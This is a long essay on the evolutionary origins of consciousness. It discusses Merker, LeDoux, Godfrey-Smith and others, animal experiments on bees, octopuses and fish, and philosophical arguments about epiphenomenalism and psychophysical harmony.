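When an animal turns its head, the whole scene sweeps across its eyes even if nothing else has moved. To act sensibly, it has to separate the changes it causes from those that happen around it. The neuroscientist Björn Merker proposed that vertebrates do this with a kind of simulation, in which the brain places the animal's body within a stable world and combines this with its current needs to choose what to do next. In *Consciousness without a Cerebral Cortex* (2007), he located the simulation in the upper brainstem, particularly around the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals from several senses and helps turn the eyes and head.

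Merker's evidence includes children with hydranencephaly, who have little or no cerebral cortex from birth. Many of them are awake and alert at times, smile and laugh, and prefer some people or tunes to others. He also relied on an old experiment with cats. A cat that loses the visual cortex on one side of its brain ignores everything on the opposite side of its visual field. If a surgeon then damages the superior colliculus, part of the midbrain, on the other side of the brain, the cat starts turning towards things on the neglected side again. The midbrain can evidently guide a good deal of behaviour without the cortex that normally works with it, but neither the children nor the cats can say what they experience.

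The insect neuroscientist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein extended the idea to insects in *What Insects Can Tell Us about the Origins of Consciousness* (2016). They argued that structures in the insect brain, including a region called the central complex, do the same job as the vertebrate midbrain. A hungry ant can walk to a place where it remembers finding food, whereas a hungry roundworm only moves about more. Barron and Klein therefore attributed experience to insects but not to roundworms. Since arthropods and vertebrates both lived in the Cambrian, awareness would be at least that old.

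This argument depends on Merker's claim that such a simulation is enough for experience in humans, and a condition called blindsight gives reason to doubt that claim. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess better than chance about what is there. Visual information still reaches their midbrain, but they report no experience of it. The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks their vision is conscious but very poor, though most researchers disagree with him.

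Blindsight shows that information can reach the midbrain without becoming a reported experience in a person whose cortex otherwise works. This doesn't completely refute Merker's view, because an animal that has only ever had midbrain-like structures might be different, as Godfrey-Smith has suggested, though it is hard to think of an observation that would test this.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, sweeps its head from side to side to find where a smell is stronger, and uses a handful of those neurons to take these movements into account. In the simplest sense, then, it distinguishes what it does from what happens to it. Barron and Klein can argue that experience requires a single model of the world, the body and the animal's needs, and that the worm has nothing so unified. But without explaining why such a model is felt, they have no principled way to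 say how unified it must be.

### Awareness as a latecomer

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks that even sophisticated behaviour can happen without experience, and that brains worked unconsciously for a very long time. In *The Deep History of Ourselves* (2019), he separates the feeling of fear from defensive survival circuits. When a rat meets a threat, circuits involving the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, make it freeze and speed up its heart. Feeling afraid, he argues, also requires the brain to represent its own state. A drug that quietens the survival circuits might therefore make an animal less timid without relieving anything that a person would call anxiety.

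LeDoux's view is a higher-order theory, on which a mental state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in that state. He links this ability to the prefrontal cortex, especially an area at its very front that is much larger in humans than in other apes. He allows that other primates, and possibly mammals and birds in general, might have a simple form of experience. Mammals and birds last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, so even on his most generous estimate, awareness could be some 200 million years younger than Feinberg and Mallatt believe. If only humans have it, it may be no more than a few million years old.

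Another theory, global workspace theory, is often used to support a late date. It holds that the brain runs many specialised processes at once, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems, including those for memory, planning and speech. In a typical experiment, researchers flash a word for a few hundredths of a second and then cover it with a pattern, a technique called masking. People say they saw no word, although their brains registered it. With a slightly longer flash, they report the word, and activity spreads suddenly across much of the cortex.

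Global workspace theory doesn't settle how old awareness is, because it doesn't specify how elaborate a workspace has to be. Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that unlimited associative learning needs an arrangement very much like a global workspace. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* looks for such an arrangement in the earliest vertebrates. If they had one, the theory would date awareness to the Cambrian, even though it is thought to imply a late origin. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who once held a higher-order theory, now accepts global workspace theory. In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), he argues that animals have only some of the components of the human workspace, and that there is no fact of the matter about whether they have felt experience.

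Latecomer theorists rely on what people report. They treat perceptions that people can report as felt and those that people can't report as unfelt, and they identify awareness with whatever happens in the brain only during the reportable ones. This is better evidence than the other accounts have, since it comes from creatures that can describe their experience. But a brain might need the broadcast, or the representation of its own state, just to make the report. And one can still ask why broadcasting a signal, or representing a state that was not felt before, should make it felt.

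If an experience owes its character to a thought about it, as higher-order theories hold, it is also hard to see how people could experience so many colours. The philosopher Ned Block points out that people can see around a million shades but have concepts for only a tiny fraction of them.

LeDoux is right that researchers should not assume an animal feels fear because it freezes. But his default assumption, that an animal's behaviour is unconscious until someone proves otherwise, goes beyond the human evidence. Jablonka and Ginsburg mention that chess players have to learn the rules consciously but apply them without thinking once they are skilled. If people can do the same thing with or without awareness, examples of people doing it unconsciously can't show whether an animal is aware when it does it.

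Reports can also be non-verbal. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (Fitch, Allen and Roskies, 2025) describes experiments in which monkeys learned to hold down a button whenever they saw a face. Researchers then showed a face to one eye and a house to the other. People shown such pictures say that they see the face for a while, then the house, then the face again. The monkeys held the button, let go and pressed it again, though the pictures stayed the same. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys and brain scans of people showed similar activity as the view switched. This evidence looks much like the evidence for awareness in people who cannot speak, though a sceptic can still say that the monkeys' brains switched between the two pictures without any experience of either.

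### Learning and noticing in humans

Birch and colleagues propose testing their theory in humans. If people are not aware of a stimulus, they should not be able to learn about it in any of the ways that make up unlimited associative learning, though they might still learn in simpler ways.

Much of the relevant research concerns trace conditioning, in which a tone might last a quarter of a second, followed by half a second of silence and then a puff of air to the eye. In delay conditioning, which is simpler, the tone continues until the puff ends. Some psychologists have found that people can learn to blink at the tone in delay conditioning without noticing that it predicts the puff, but that they have to notice the connection to learn in trace conditioning.

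Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, tested a more complicated kind of learning. Eighty-one people sat with their eyes closed while electrodes recorded their brain activity. On each trial they heard the name of an animal or a piece of clothing, felt a vibration on their left or right hand, and then heard a sound. For the first 30 trials, each category of word always went with the same hand, and the sound was harmless. Half of the next 220 trials broke this rule, and in those, a loud burst of noise followed about a second after the vibration began.

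Both kinds of word and both hands came before the noise equally often, so only the combination could predict it. Nobody told the participants to look for a rule. In interviews afterwards, 50 could describe the rule and 31 could not. Only those who could describe it showed signs of learning in their brain activity, including a larger slow wave just before the noise, which the researchers took as a sign of expectation.

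This result fits the theory in some ways, since the task involved a new combination of stimuli and a gap before the noise. But "awareness" here means knowing the rule. The 31 people who never worked out the rule still heard the words and the noise and felt the vibrations, so they failed to learn despite experiencing the stimuli. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when someone has no experience of a stimulus.

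It also doesn't establish whether knowing the rule caused the learning. Some people may have been able to state the rule because they had learned it. The two groups already differed in brain rhythms linked with attention before the loud noises began, so closer attention might have produced both the learning and the knowledge of the rule.

The link between awareness and fear conditioning looks fairly robust. In *Contingency Awareness and Fear Conditioning*, Li, Menger and colleagues (2025) studied 895 people using different versions of a task. Between 47 and 96 per cent of people noticed what predicted the unpleasant event, depending on the version, and they found that only these people learned to respond to the signal. Pavlov and colleagues also cite an analysis of thirty earlier studies that found no compelling evidence of fear conditioning in people who had not noticed the connection.

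Studies that hide the stimulus come closer to the test that Birch and colleagues want, but their results are mixed. *Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear‐Conditioned Faces* notes that only some experiments found fear conditioning with masked pictures, and that critics suspect some participants had glimpsed the pictures. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, raises such findings as a challenge to their theory. However, the theory allows for simple fear conditioning without experience, so such conditioning would not refute it. A counterexample would be someone who learned about new combinations of stimuli, across a time gap, when they never consciously saw the stimuli.

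### Optimistic bees and injured octopuses

*The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews a test of whether bumblebees can be in something like a good mood. Bees learned that a blue target on the left of a wall held sugar water and that a green one on the right did not. They flew straight to the blue target and hesitated before the green one. When experimenters offered a turquoise target in between, the bees took an intermediate time to reach it. But bees that had received an unexpected drop of sugar water (about 0.005 millilitres) approached the turquoise target faster, as if they expected more from it. The effect depended on dopamine, a chemical that also plays a part in reward in mammals.

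Critics have suggested that the sugar only made the bees more motivated. Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is itself a mental state, so this explanation replaces one emotion with another. But "motivated" may mean only that the bee is readier to approach things, whether or not it feels anything. A later experiment is a better answer to the critics, because it compared these explanations directly and the results still supported an emotion-like bias in judgement. The experimenters measured a change in how the bees judged an uncertain signal, and calling this optimism in the human sense assumes that the change feels like something.

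An experiment on octopuses comes closer to testing for pain. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes how researchers injected acetic acid into an octopus's arm. The animal groomed the spot and afterwards avoided the chamber where it had been injected. Injured octopuses also came to prefer a chamber where they had received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, while octopuses injected with harmless salt water instead of acid did not. The injured animals seem to have valued the relief.

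However, the experiment had no group that received acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. That group would have shown whether the lidocaine made the chamber attractive or whether injured octopuses would have preferred it anyway, for instance because the acid had started to sting somewhere else. With that group, the experiment would be good evidence that octopuses seek relief from injury, though it would still leave open whether the injury hurts.

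### Could the same behaviour happen without feeling?

Any behaviour that researchers use as a sign of awareness might also occur without it, and this seems to have happened in at least one case. Many animals that are repeatedly given shocks they cannot escape stop trying to get away, even once escape becomes possible. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. It looks like despair, but Chittka and colleagues report that it also occurs in headless cockroaches and in rats with severed spinal cords, whose brains can no longer control the affected part of the body.

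Chittka and colleagues argue that nobody should rely on a single sign of awareness. Antidepressants reduce helplessness in some intact insects, and the researchers think the drugs would be unlikely to do this in an animal whose brain was disconnected. Bees also show selective attention, respond to false alarms after simulated spider attacks, and roll small balls about for no reward, as if in play. The researchers agree that basic associative learning is not enough to show awareness. They don't claim certainty, but they think that many different signs together make it increasingly probable that insects feel something.

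This is reasonable if each sign has some independent connection with feeling. It is less persuasive if all the signs could occur without feeling because a brain can process information without experiencing it. In that case, ten signs might be little better as evidence than one. Humans are the only animals in which researchers can check which signs accompany reported experience, and they are a single species with an unusual brain.

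The philosophers Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne are more hopeful. They compare verbal reports with putting a hand in water to judge its temperature. People had to begin that way, but they later developed thermometers, which they now trust more. Similarly, researchers could start with human reports, find a group of abilities and brain responses that come and go with experience, and look for the same group in other animals.

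Birch and colleagues suggest testing whether hiding a stimulus, by masking or a similar method, stops a bee from learning about complex patterns but leaves its simpler learning intact. If it did, bees would have a division much like the one between conscious and unconscious perception in people. That would be far better evidence than any present experiment provides. But physicists could trust thermometers partly because they came to understand why heat makes mercury expand, and nobody yet has a comparable explanation of why these abilities should go with experience.

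### What the dates apply to

Biologists can date capacities in two main ways, by looking for eyes, limbs and sometimes traces of brains in fossils, and by working out which abilities living animals probably inherited from a common ancestor. Birch and colleagues point to well-preserved fossil brains of early arthropods and vertebrates as evidence that unlimited associative learning evolved by the middle of the Cambrian. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* also places the first awareness in the Cambrian.

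Neither method gives a precise answer. A fossil brain shows the size and position of its parts but not what the animal could learn. Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish all descend from a bony fish that lived well after the Cambrian, so an ability they inherited from it may not have existed in the first vertebrates. To find out, researchers would also need to test lampreys and hagfish, whose line split off earlier. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish belong to a group that arose long after the first cephalopods. If only that group has the relevant kind of learning, awareness in cephalopods might be much younger than the Cambrian. Feinberg leaves open whether awareness began with this group or with earlier cephalopods.

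More fossils and better experiments could settle many of these questions. With a complete record of every stage between an animal like amphioxus and the first fish with a map of its surroundings, biologists might be able to say when sight and touch first came together in one map, and perhaps when the animals became able to learn about complex patterns. Feinberg and Mallatt would take the combined map as a sign of awareness, Ginsburg and Jablonka would look for the learning, and LeDoux would say that nothing had yet been felt. They could agree on every detail of the record and still disagree about awareness, because the record would not show why any of these changes should be felt.

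## Whether the evolution of action explains a point of view

Peter Godfrey-Smith has made the most developed attempt to explain from within biology why any of these changes should be felt. He asks how there came to be subjects, beings that perceive the world from a point of view and act on it, rather than how neurons produce the redness of red. Nagel described the problem of consciousness in terms of points of view, and Godfrey-Smith (2017), in *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, takes this description literally. He thinks that if biologists can explain how subjects evolved, they have explained experience too, because experience is "the biology of subjectivity from the subject's point of view".

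According to a review of his book *Metazoa* (2020) in The Philosophers' Magazine, Godfrey-Smith accepts a form of identity theory, in which the activity of a sensing and acting body is experience, rather than producing it as a further result. Papineau gives the same answer, but Godfrey-Smith adds a history of how the activity evolved, and he hopes that knowing this history will make the identity easier to believe.

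### What a moment of experience includes

In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) starts from human experience and works backwards. He discusses a driver on a dull road who has been daydreaming and suddenly realises that many miles have gone by. The philosopher David Armstrong introduced the example, and people now often use it to argue that the driver did not experience the road while daydreaming. Some researchers believe that a person can be conscious of only one thing at a time.

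Godfrey-Smith disagrees. Even if the driver is thinking only about tomorrow's plans, being that driver would feel different on a softer seat, soon after a meal, or with no road to deal with. He calls the total way things feel to someone at a moment an "experiential profile". It usually has something at the centre of attention, but background sights and sounds, posture, mood and tiredness all contribute.

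He reports this as what he observes, and admits that it could be wrong. A person whose attention jumped very quickly between the road and a song might not be able to tell that they weren't experiencing both together. He also supposes that breadth came first in evolution, and that working memory and verbal report reshaped experience later, but he can't be sure of this order. Some animals seem rather disunified, with separate streams of sensory information and brain halves that do different jobs, so the breadth of human experience may be a late addition.

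### Bodies that act as one

The history begins with single cells. All known cells sense their surroundings and respond in ways that matter to their survival. Biologists call this minimal cognition. Godfrey-Smith thinks minimal cognition already includes part of what makes up experience, such as a thin sort of point of view. Unlike Reber, he does not conclude that bacteria feel anything.

Animals had to develop these abilities again on a larger scale. A single membrane holds a cell together, but a body of many cells can act as a unit only if its parts coordinate. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, use the term "body-self" for the organisation that makes this possible, which includes the animal's senses, moving parts and shape. They think even animals without neurons can have a partial body-self. A freshwater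 sponge, for example, pumps water through its canals, and cells near the outlet may sense when a blockage reduces the flow. The sponge then contracts its canals in a slow "sneeze" that expels the waste.

Godfrey-Smith assumes that the first nervous systems evolved in animals shaped roughly like the relatives of today's jellyfish, and that these systems mainly coordinated movement. The freshwater polyp *Hydra* has four separate nerve nets with different roles. They generate their own rhythms, which the animal's simple senses can alter, so they do more than pass signals from stimulus to muscle. Jellyfish that swim actively have better senses and more unified behaviour. Biologists can only reconstruct the steps between sponges and nerve nets indirectly, because no living animal has an intermediate form of nervous system.

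### Telling actions from events

Godfrey-Smith agrees with Merker that a moving animal has to distinguish the sensory changes it causes from those caused by outside events. Biologists call the first kind reafference and the second exafference.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which sweeps its head from side to side, handles a simple version of this problem. The smell of food may grow stronger on one swing and weaker on the next. To steer by this change, the worm must also register which way its head was moving when the smell changed. Jékely and colleagues describe RIA interneurons, which exchange signals with the neurons controlling the head. Calcium levels in different parts of an RIA cell track the head's movements. By combining this record with the change in smell, the worm can bend towards the side where the smell was stronger. An internal signal that tracks an animal's own movements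 is called a corollary discharge, and a copy of a motor command used for this purpose is often called an efference copy.

Besides correcting for its own movements, the worm here learns where the food is by moving. Godfrey-Smith's human example is a device for blind people that turns video camera images into vibrations or mild electrical stimulation on the skin. Lakhany (2025) recounts in *Evolution & Experience* that users come to experience objects located in space instead of patterns on their skin, but only if they control the camera themselves. Action evidently contributes to experiencing a world outside oneself. But the users were already conscious, so the device can't show how a creature comes to have experience in the first place.

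An animal can also separate its own effects from outside events without any such signal. The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* swims by beating tiny hairs, which drive water past its body. Some of its flow sensors sit at the very front of its head, where this self-made current is still, so they are well placed to detect outside currents. The shape of the larva's body serves the same purpose as a corollary discharge in other animals, and nothing in the larva needs to represent a self.

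Jékely and colleagues think that a corollary discharge gives an animal a self in a richer sense, because its neurons actively mark the difference between self and other. So far researchers know of such circuits only in bilaterians, though jellyfish may have them too.

Other theorists have drawn very different conclusions from the same kind of circuit. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* argues that a felt sensation requires at least a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and an interneuron between them, which very simple animals could have. Andrews and Miller (2025), in *The social origins of consciousness*, suggest that the circuit may have been duplicated around the Cambrian, and that the spare copy became the basis of sensory awareness. Fitch and colleagues report that the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey also gives efference copies a central role but confines felt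 experience to mammals and birds. Evidence about the circuit cannot establish when awareness began without an explanation of what makes its activity felt.

### Brain-wide activity and the Cambrian

Besides reafference, Godfrey-Smith relies on evidence from a review by the neuroscientists Harris Kaplan and Manuel Zimmer. In both vertebrates and invertebrates, patterns of activity linked to what the animal is doing spread across much of the brain, including areas that researchers had thought of as sensory. Nobody yet knows whether the patterns direct the animal's actions, register them or do both. If these animals all inherited the patterns from their common ancestor, the patterns are older than the Cambrian.

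Because these patterns of neural activity are so widespread, a sight or a touch can alter them at many points, so what the animal sees, how its body is positioned and what it is doing can all affect a single brain state. In the Cambrian, animals began to hunt and flee from one another, and many evolved better eyes and more agile bodies. Godfrey-Smith proposes that neural activity that had mainly coordinated movement became the basis for dealing with distant objects and telling self from other. He calls this the "experientialization" of neural activity.

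In 2017 Godfrey-Smith tentatively suggested that experience might have evolved by more than one route, mainly through sensing in one lineage and through evaluation in another. He pointed out that spiders have sophisticated senses, but that nobody had clearly shown that they learn from the good and bad results of their actions. Some slugs and snails can learn this way, although their eyes are simpler.

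In his account, sensing, coordinated action, a distinction between self and other, and brain-wide activity each have their own history. People call the result "experience" when these features come together in creatures like themselves, and no "inner light waits to come on" at any stage. He expects some animals to fall between having experience and lacking it, which raises the separate question of whether awareness can be partly present.

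### Why this arrangement should be felt

Godfrey-Smith asks why all this activity should be "experience-like" at all. His main answer is that the activity resembles an experiential profile. If many senses and bodily conditions affect one overall state of the brain, it makes sense that a moment of experience would include a scene, a posture and a mood together. He says that once he pictures such an animal, he finds it hard not to think of it as something like an experiencing being.

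He adds that intuitions like this "don't count for much on their own". He has noticed that philosophers and scientists who emphasise the brain's own activity, rather than its responses to stimuli, tend to worry less about the mind-body problem. They may have a better picture of the brain. But people also tend to think of anything active as alive and a little like a mind, so the picture may seem to explain more than it does.

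He has a similar worry about the unity of experience. Brains have to work to join a colour to the right shape, and they sometimes get it wrong, so a theory in which everything comes together without effort would be "too easy". He suggests that simpler animals might have a vaguer experience, in which many influences blend without separate colours and shapes. He also says much of his history describes how things could have happened. His view of the first nervous systems could be wrong, as could his claim that large-scale patterns had an ancient role in them.

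These cautions are justified, because the resemblance explains why an animal's experience would be broad, if it has any, but not why it has any. The surface of a pond is also a single state that wind, rain and passing fish affect together, and few people think the pond feels them. Godfrey-Smith can fairly reply that a pond does not act and has no point of view, but then breadth is not enough to explain experience, and much of the explanation has to come from having a point of view.

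More biological detail might not help answer this question. De Weerd and Dung (2025) challenge the general assumption that evolution provides independent evidence about what consciousness is or which animals have it. Godfrey-Smith takes his description of experience from human introspection, then looks for something in the history of animals that matches it. A different description would have led him to look for something else.

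Godfrey-Smith thinks that part of the explanatory gap will always remain and that this is harmless, because reading a description of a state is never the same as being in it. Strawson could accept that and still ask why being in some physical states feels like anything. Godfrey-Smith's history makes the appearance of awareness look less sudden, because each change in the animal follows naturally from earlier ones. But the last step, from a complex subject to one that feels, still depends on the identity claim.

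### Points of view that nobody feels

Peter Carruthers disputes the idea that a point of view has any special link with experience. As Godfrey-Smith reports his objection, one kind of point of view only means that a perception is partial, taking in some of what is there and missing the rest, and unconscious perception is partial too.

Carruthers's main example is the dorsal stream, a pathway in the brain that uses vision to guide movement. In one case, a woman with brain damage could not say how a slot was tilted, yet she turned a card to the correct angle when she posted it through. Her visual system must have registered the slot from where she stood and in relation to her hand. If she did not experience the tilt, her brain used information from a point of view to guide her action without any feeling of what it registered.

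Godfrey-Smith answered a related argument in 2017. Experiments may show that people can do each of several things unconsciously while they are conscious of something else, but it does not follow that they could do them all at once while conscious of nothing. The people in the experiments are awake, and there is something it is like to be them throughout. He also cites Feinberg and Mallatt's view that the unconscious abilities in such experiments are too weak for a fish to survive on.

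Godfrey-Smith is right that nobody can infer from these cases that an animal could be entirely unconscious. But Carruthers needs only one unfelt perception to show that a process can have a point of view without being felt. To avoid this conclusion, Godfrey-Smith has to say that the relevant point of view belongs to the whole animal, and that a single brain pathway has one only in a weaker sense. This fits his emphasis on integration, but he then has to explain why integrating more of an animal's activity should make it felt when a smaller integrated part is not.

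### Lakhany's defence of a late origin

Lakhany argues that Godfrey-Smith's earlier book *Other Minds*, which rejects the latecomer view, gives experience no role. In it, Godfrey-Smith pointed to pain, thirst and the urge to breathe, which intrude on more organised thought and seem to be old forms of experience. He found it implausible that such states felt like nothing until complex brains evolved. Lakhany replies that this argument treats similar behaviour as a sign of similar feeling. Latecomer theorists never accepted that inference, because they tie experience to the way a brain distributes information.

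Lakhany's own case begins with global workspace theory. On his reading, broadcasting information across the brain lets a person work through a problem in several steps or plan ahead. Simpler animals seem to manage without this broadcasting. If unconscious processing explains everything they do, he argues, we have no reason to suppose they also have experience.

Lakhany then tries to find a role for experience in Godfrey-Smith's view. He takes four features from Godfrey-Smith's work: an animal senses and acts, its actions affect what it senses next, it has some memory, and it distinguishes itself from other things. Together, these features might let experience direct the animal's mental activity towards a goal. This role is Lakhany's reconstruction, since Godfrey-Smith had told him in 2019 that he did not regard the four features as necessary or sufficient for experience.

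Lakhany objects that rats seem to have all four features even after surgeons have removed all of the brain above the midbrain. Such rats struggle against a feeding tube, push at it with their forepaws and cry out. After an injection, they try to bite the syringe and lick the injected spot. He doubts that they feel anything, and concludes that the four features can occur without experience.

This argument is good only for someone who already doubts that the rats feel anything. The rats still have a midbrain, where Merker located the simulation that he thinks is enough for experience. He could therefore accept every detail of their behaviour and still conclude that they may well be in pain.

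Godfrey-Smith and Lakhany also disagree about how to interpret an experiment on zebrafish. Experimenters injected the fish with a chemical thought to cause pain and dissolved a painkiller in the part of the tank that the fish normally liked less. The injected fish tended to move there. Godfrey-Smith argued that evolution could not have given them a reflex for such an unusual situation. Lakhany suggests a simpler mechanism, in which a fish keeps swimming while its injury receptors are active and stops where they become inactive. This could explain the result without any experience of relief, so the experiment does not settle the question in favor of either view.

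Lakhany's demand for a function is less damaging than it first seems, because Godfrey-Smith now denies that experience has a function separate from those of animal action, and an identity theorist doesn't need one. If pain is a certain kind of activity in an animal, it does whatever that activity does. The demand is also a problem for Lakhany's own view, because he has explained why a workspace would be useful but not why using one should feel like anything.

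Godfrey-Smith and Lakhany are now closer on gradual evolution. Godfrey-Smith had objected that theories on which experience evolved late make it appear abruptly. Lakhany answers that working memory and the sharing of information could both have improved gradually. By 2021 Godfrey-Smith had himself accepted that experience might have evolved both gradually and late.

### The account after 2021

Godfrey-Smith has since given more weight to the physical properties of neurons. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), a talk to a New York University programme, he calls his view the "neural dynamics of subjectivity". It combines the earlier claims about agents and points of view with a claim about nervous systems. Neurons send signals to particular other neurons across synapses, but they also take part in large, diffuse electrical rhythms, which scalp electrodes can detect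 as brain waves. He conjectures that this combination is crucial to experience. His 2024 paper *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* applies this view to animals only distantly related to humans.

His main evidence comes from fruit flies. In one experiment, flies saw a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates, and researchers could detect each rate in the fly's brain. The flies normally attended to the larger object. The researchers then trained them to associate the smaller object with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit in the brain. Afterwards the flies attended to the smaller object more often, and a faster rhythm that the brain produces by itself, at about 20 to 30 cycles per second, became synchronized with that object's flicker. Researchers had previously found that activity in this range drops when flies are in a sleep-like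 state.

These results connect the rhythms with attention and wakefulness, which also affect human experience. They don't show that the fly feels anything when it attends to an object. Chalmers objected that Crick and Koch's oscillations don't explain why experience accompanies them, and the same objection applies here.

In 2021 Godfrey-Smith wanted to get away from asking which organisms are in or out, but in 2023 he drew a firmer boundary, summing up part of his position as "Plants and bacteria are out." He still expected a grey area among simple animals. He said he did not know whether nematodes had the large-scale activity he considered important, although a 2021 paper he wrote with Jékely and others had listed them among the animals with brain-wide patterns linked to action. It is therefore unclear whether the worm that tracks its own head movements falls inside his boundary.

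Godfrey-Smith also argued that ordinary computers lack this kind of activity whatever program they run, though a machine with something physically similar might be conscious. Many philosophers think that if a person's neurons were replaced one by one with chips that did the same job, the person's experience would stay the same. He replies that no chip would do exactly the same job, and that tiny differences in timing would build up, so there is no reason to assume that experience would be unaffected. His reply removes one argument against the importance of biology, but, as he says, it does not show that the biological details matter.

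Ned Block also suspects that biology matters, but he suggests a different feature, the constant switching between electrical and chemical signals in nervous systems. Godfrey-Smith objects that he can't see how this would help explain experience itself. Block in turn questions whether the rhythms matter a great deal, because electric lights and similar sources constantly expose people to flicker that might disturb their brain rhythms, and the effects on experience should then be more obvious. Godfrey-Smith replied in the talk, "Good question." If the rhythms turn out not to matter, he will have to rely on the idea of a point of view, and Carruthers's objection will be harder to answer.

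## Whether natural selection can explain awareness

Biologists often explain a trait by what it did for the animals that had it. Awareness is hard to explain this way. In *Explaining Feeling* (2019), a blog reply to a panpsychist, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad said he only wanted to know how and why some organisms "feel rather than just funct". A hooked trout survives by thrashing free and avoiding similar bait afterwards. If its nerves and muscles can do all this, it is hard to see what the pain adds.

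### Kastrup and Coyne

The philosopher and computer scientist Bernardo Kastrup concluded that awareness could not have evolved if materialism is true. In his 2020 essay *Consciousness Cannot Have Evolved*, he argued that materialists describe physical things entirely in quantities, such as mass, charge and spin, and that only these quantities have effects. For example, the charges of a proton and an electron make them attract each other.

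Felt qualities differ from quantities. Someone could have told Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that red light oscillates about 430 trillion times a second, but she still wouldn't have known what red looks like. If only quantities have effects, felt qualities have none, so having them doesn't make an animal more likely to survive. Kastrup inferred that natural selection could not have produced awareness and that awareness must have existed from the beginning. He is an idealist, not a panpsychist, and thinks that reality is fundamentally mental and that a brain is only how someone's inner life looks from outside.

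Coyne replied in *Muddled philosopher* (2020), a post on Why Evolution Is True, that traits can evolve without selection favouring them. Blood is red only because haemoglobin is, and many changes in DNA spread by chance. He also thought that feelings might well help animals reproduce, since people who enjoy sex probably have more of it. He had never seen a definition of materialism that required everything physical to be measurable, and said that people know they have livers through observation rather than measurement.

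In *Dim-witted biologist*, Kastrup (2020) answered that materialists can observe a liver, but they believe it consists of particles that physicists describe entirely in quantities. He was right that the liver example missed his point, but wrong to say that Coyne had conceded that awareness has no function. Coyne had called awareness a possible by-product and also described functions that pleasure and pain might have.

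Both men accept that selection can favour only what has effects, but they disagree about whether materialists must say that felt qualities have no effects. Kastrup assumes that if physicists describe everything in quantities, nothing physical can have a felt quality. But a description may let us predict how something moves and still leave out some facts about it. An identity theorist would say that the look of red is a brain process and so has all of that process's effects. Kastrup would reply that no quantity could be a quality. This reply restates the explanatory gap, which does not depend on whether animals evolved.

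### Feelings without effects

Some philosophers, called epiphenomenalists, think that brain processes cause experiences but that experiences have no physical effects. Thomas Huxley, Darwin's ally, compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which sounds while the engine runs but doesn't help drive it.

If this is right, selection could not have favoured awareness directly. If two trout had identical nerves but only one felt the hook, both would thrash in the same way, avoid the same bait and leave the same number of offspring.

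Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, suggest that awareness could still have arisen as a by-product of something useful, namely complex brains. Biologists call such by-products spandrels, after the curved spaces that appear between arches when builders put a dome on top of them. The blind spot in the human eye is an example. It has no use, but it exists because the optic nerve has to leave through the retina.

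A by-product can even be harmful. Robinson and colleagues imagine a species with useful horns that happen to be bright white, which attracts predators. Selection would eventually get rid of the white horns if the animals could grow darker ones, but if their horns can only be white, the colour will last as long as the horns are worth the risk. Similarly, awareness could have survived despite doing some harm, if animals couldn't have had such useful brains without it.

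A by-product can have effects. The human cortex's pinkish-grey colour affects the light it reflects but has presumably never helped anyone survive. Epiphenomenalists have to treat awareness as a by-product or an accident, but someone can call awareness a by-product and still believe that it moves muscles.

Robinson and colleagues also discuss evidence that awareness does something useful. During some epileptic seizures, people go on driving or playing the piano, apparently without being conscious, but they seem unable to make new plans or important decisions. Planning may need awareness, or the seizure may disrupt the two separately, so these cases don't settle the question.

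Calling awareness a by-product doesn't make it easy to explain. Mikhalevich (2025) points out in *Consciousness at sea* that biologists have to explain both the useful trait and how its development produces the by-product. Anatomists can do this for the blind spot. For awareness, Robinson and colleagues suggest that a law of nature may make any brain conscious if it has enough closely connected parts. Unless something explains that law, it is brute, like those of Broad and Chalmers.

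### James on pleasure and pain

William James thought that epiphenomenalists, who hold that feelings have no effects, could not explain why feelings suit an animal's needs so well. In *The Principles of Psychology*, he observed that suffocation, hunger, burns and wounds are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. He added that an animal that enjoyed suffocating, and acted on the feeling, would live for only four or five minutes. But if feelings had no effects, an animal could find burning delightful and breathing agonising and still survive just as well.

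Hedda Hassel Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* (2017), takes up James's problem. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Pleasure usually accompanies what helps an animal to survive and reproduce, and pain what harms it.
2. This match is too regular to be chance, so natural selection must have produced it.
3. Selection could have produced it only if feelings affect what animals do.
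4. So feelings have physical effects, and epiphenomenalism is false.

The first step has exceptions, such as chronic pain that lasts long after an injury, but the general pattern is clear. The third step is weaker than it looks. If a law of nature tied pain to whatever brain state makes animals withdraw, selection would favour animals that enter this state when they touch something hot. Those animals would feel pain even if the pain itself did nothing.

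An epiphenomenalist can therefore use selection to explain why burns hurt. But this explanation assumes a law that links withdrawal with pain rather than pleasure. Selection could not have produced that law, so the good fortune that James noticed remains unexplained.

### The debate over psychophysical harmony

Philosophers now call this good fortune psychophysical harmony. Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett argue in *Psychophysical Harmony* that evolutionary explanations presuppose this harmony and can't account for it. Selection explains why animals have a brain state that makes them avoid damage, but not why that state hurts rather than feeling pleasant or like a buzzing noise. If the laws linking brain states to feelings had swapped pleasure and pain, people would avoid pleasure and seek pain.

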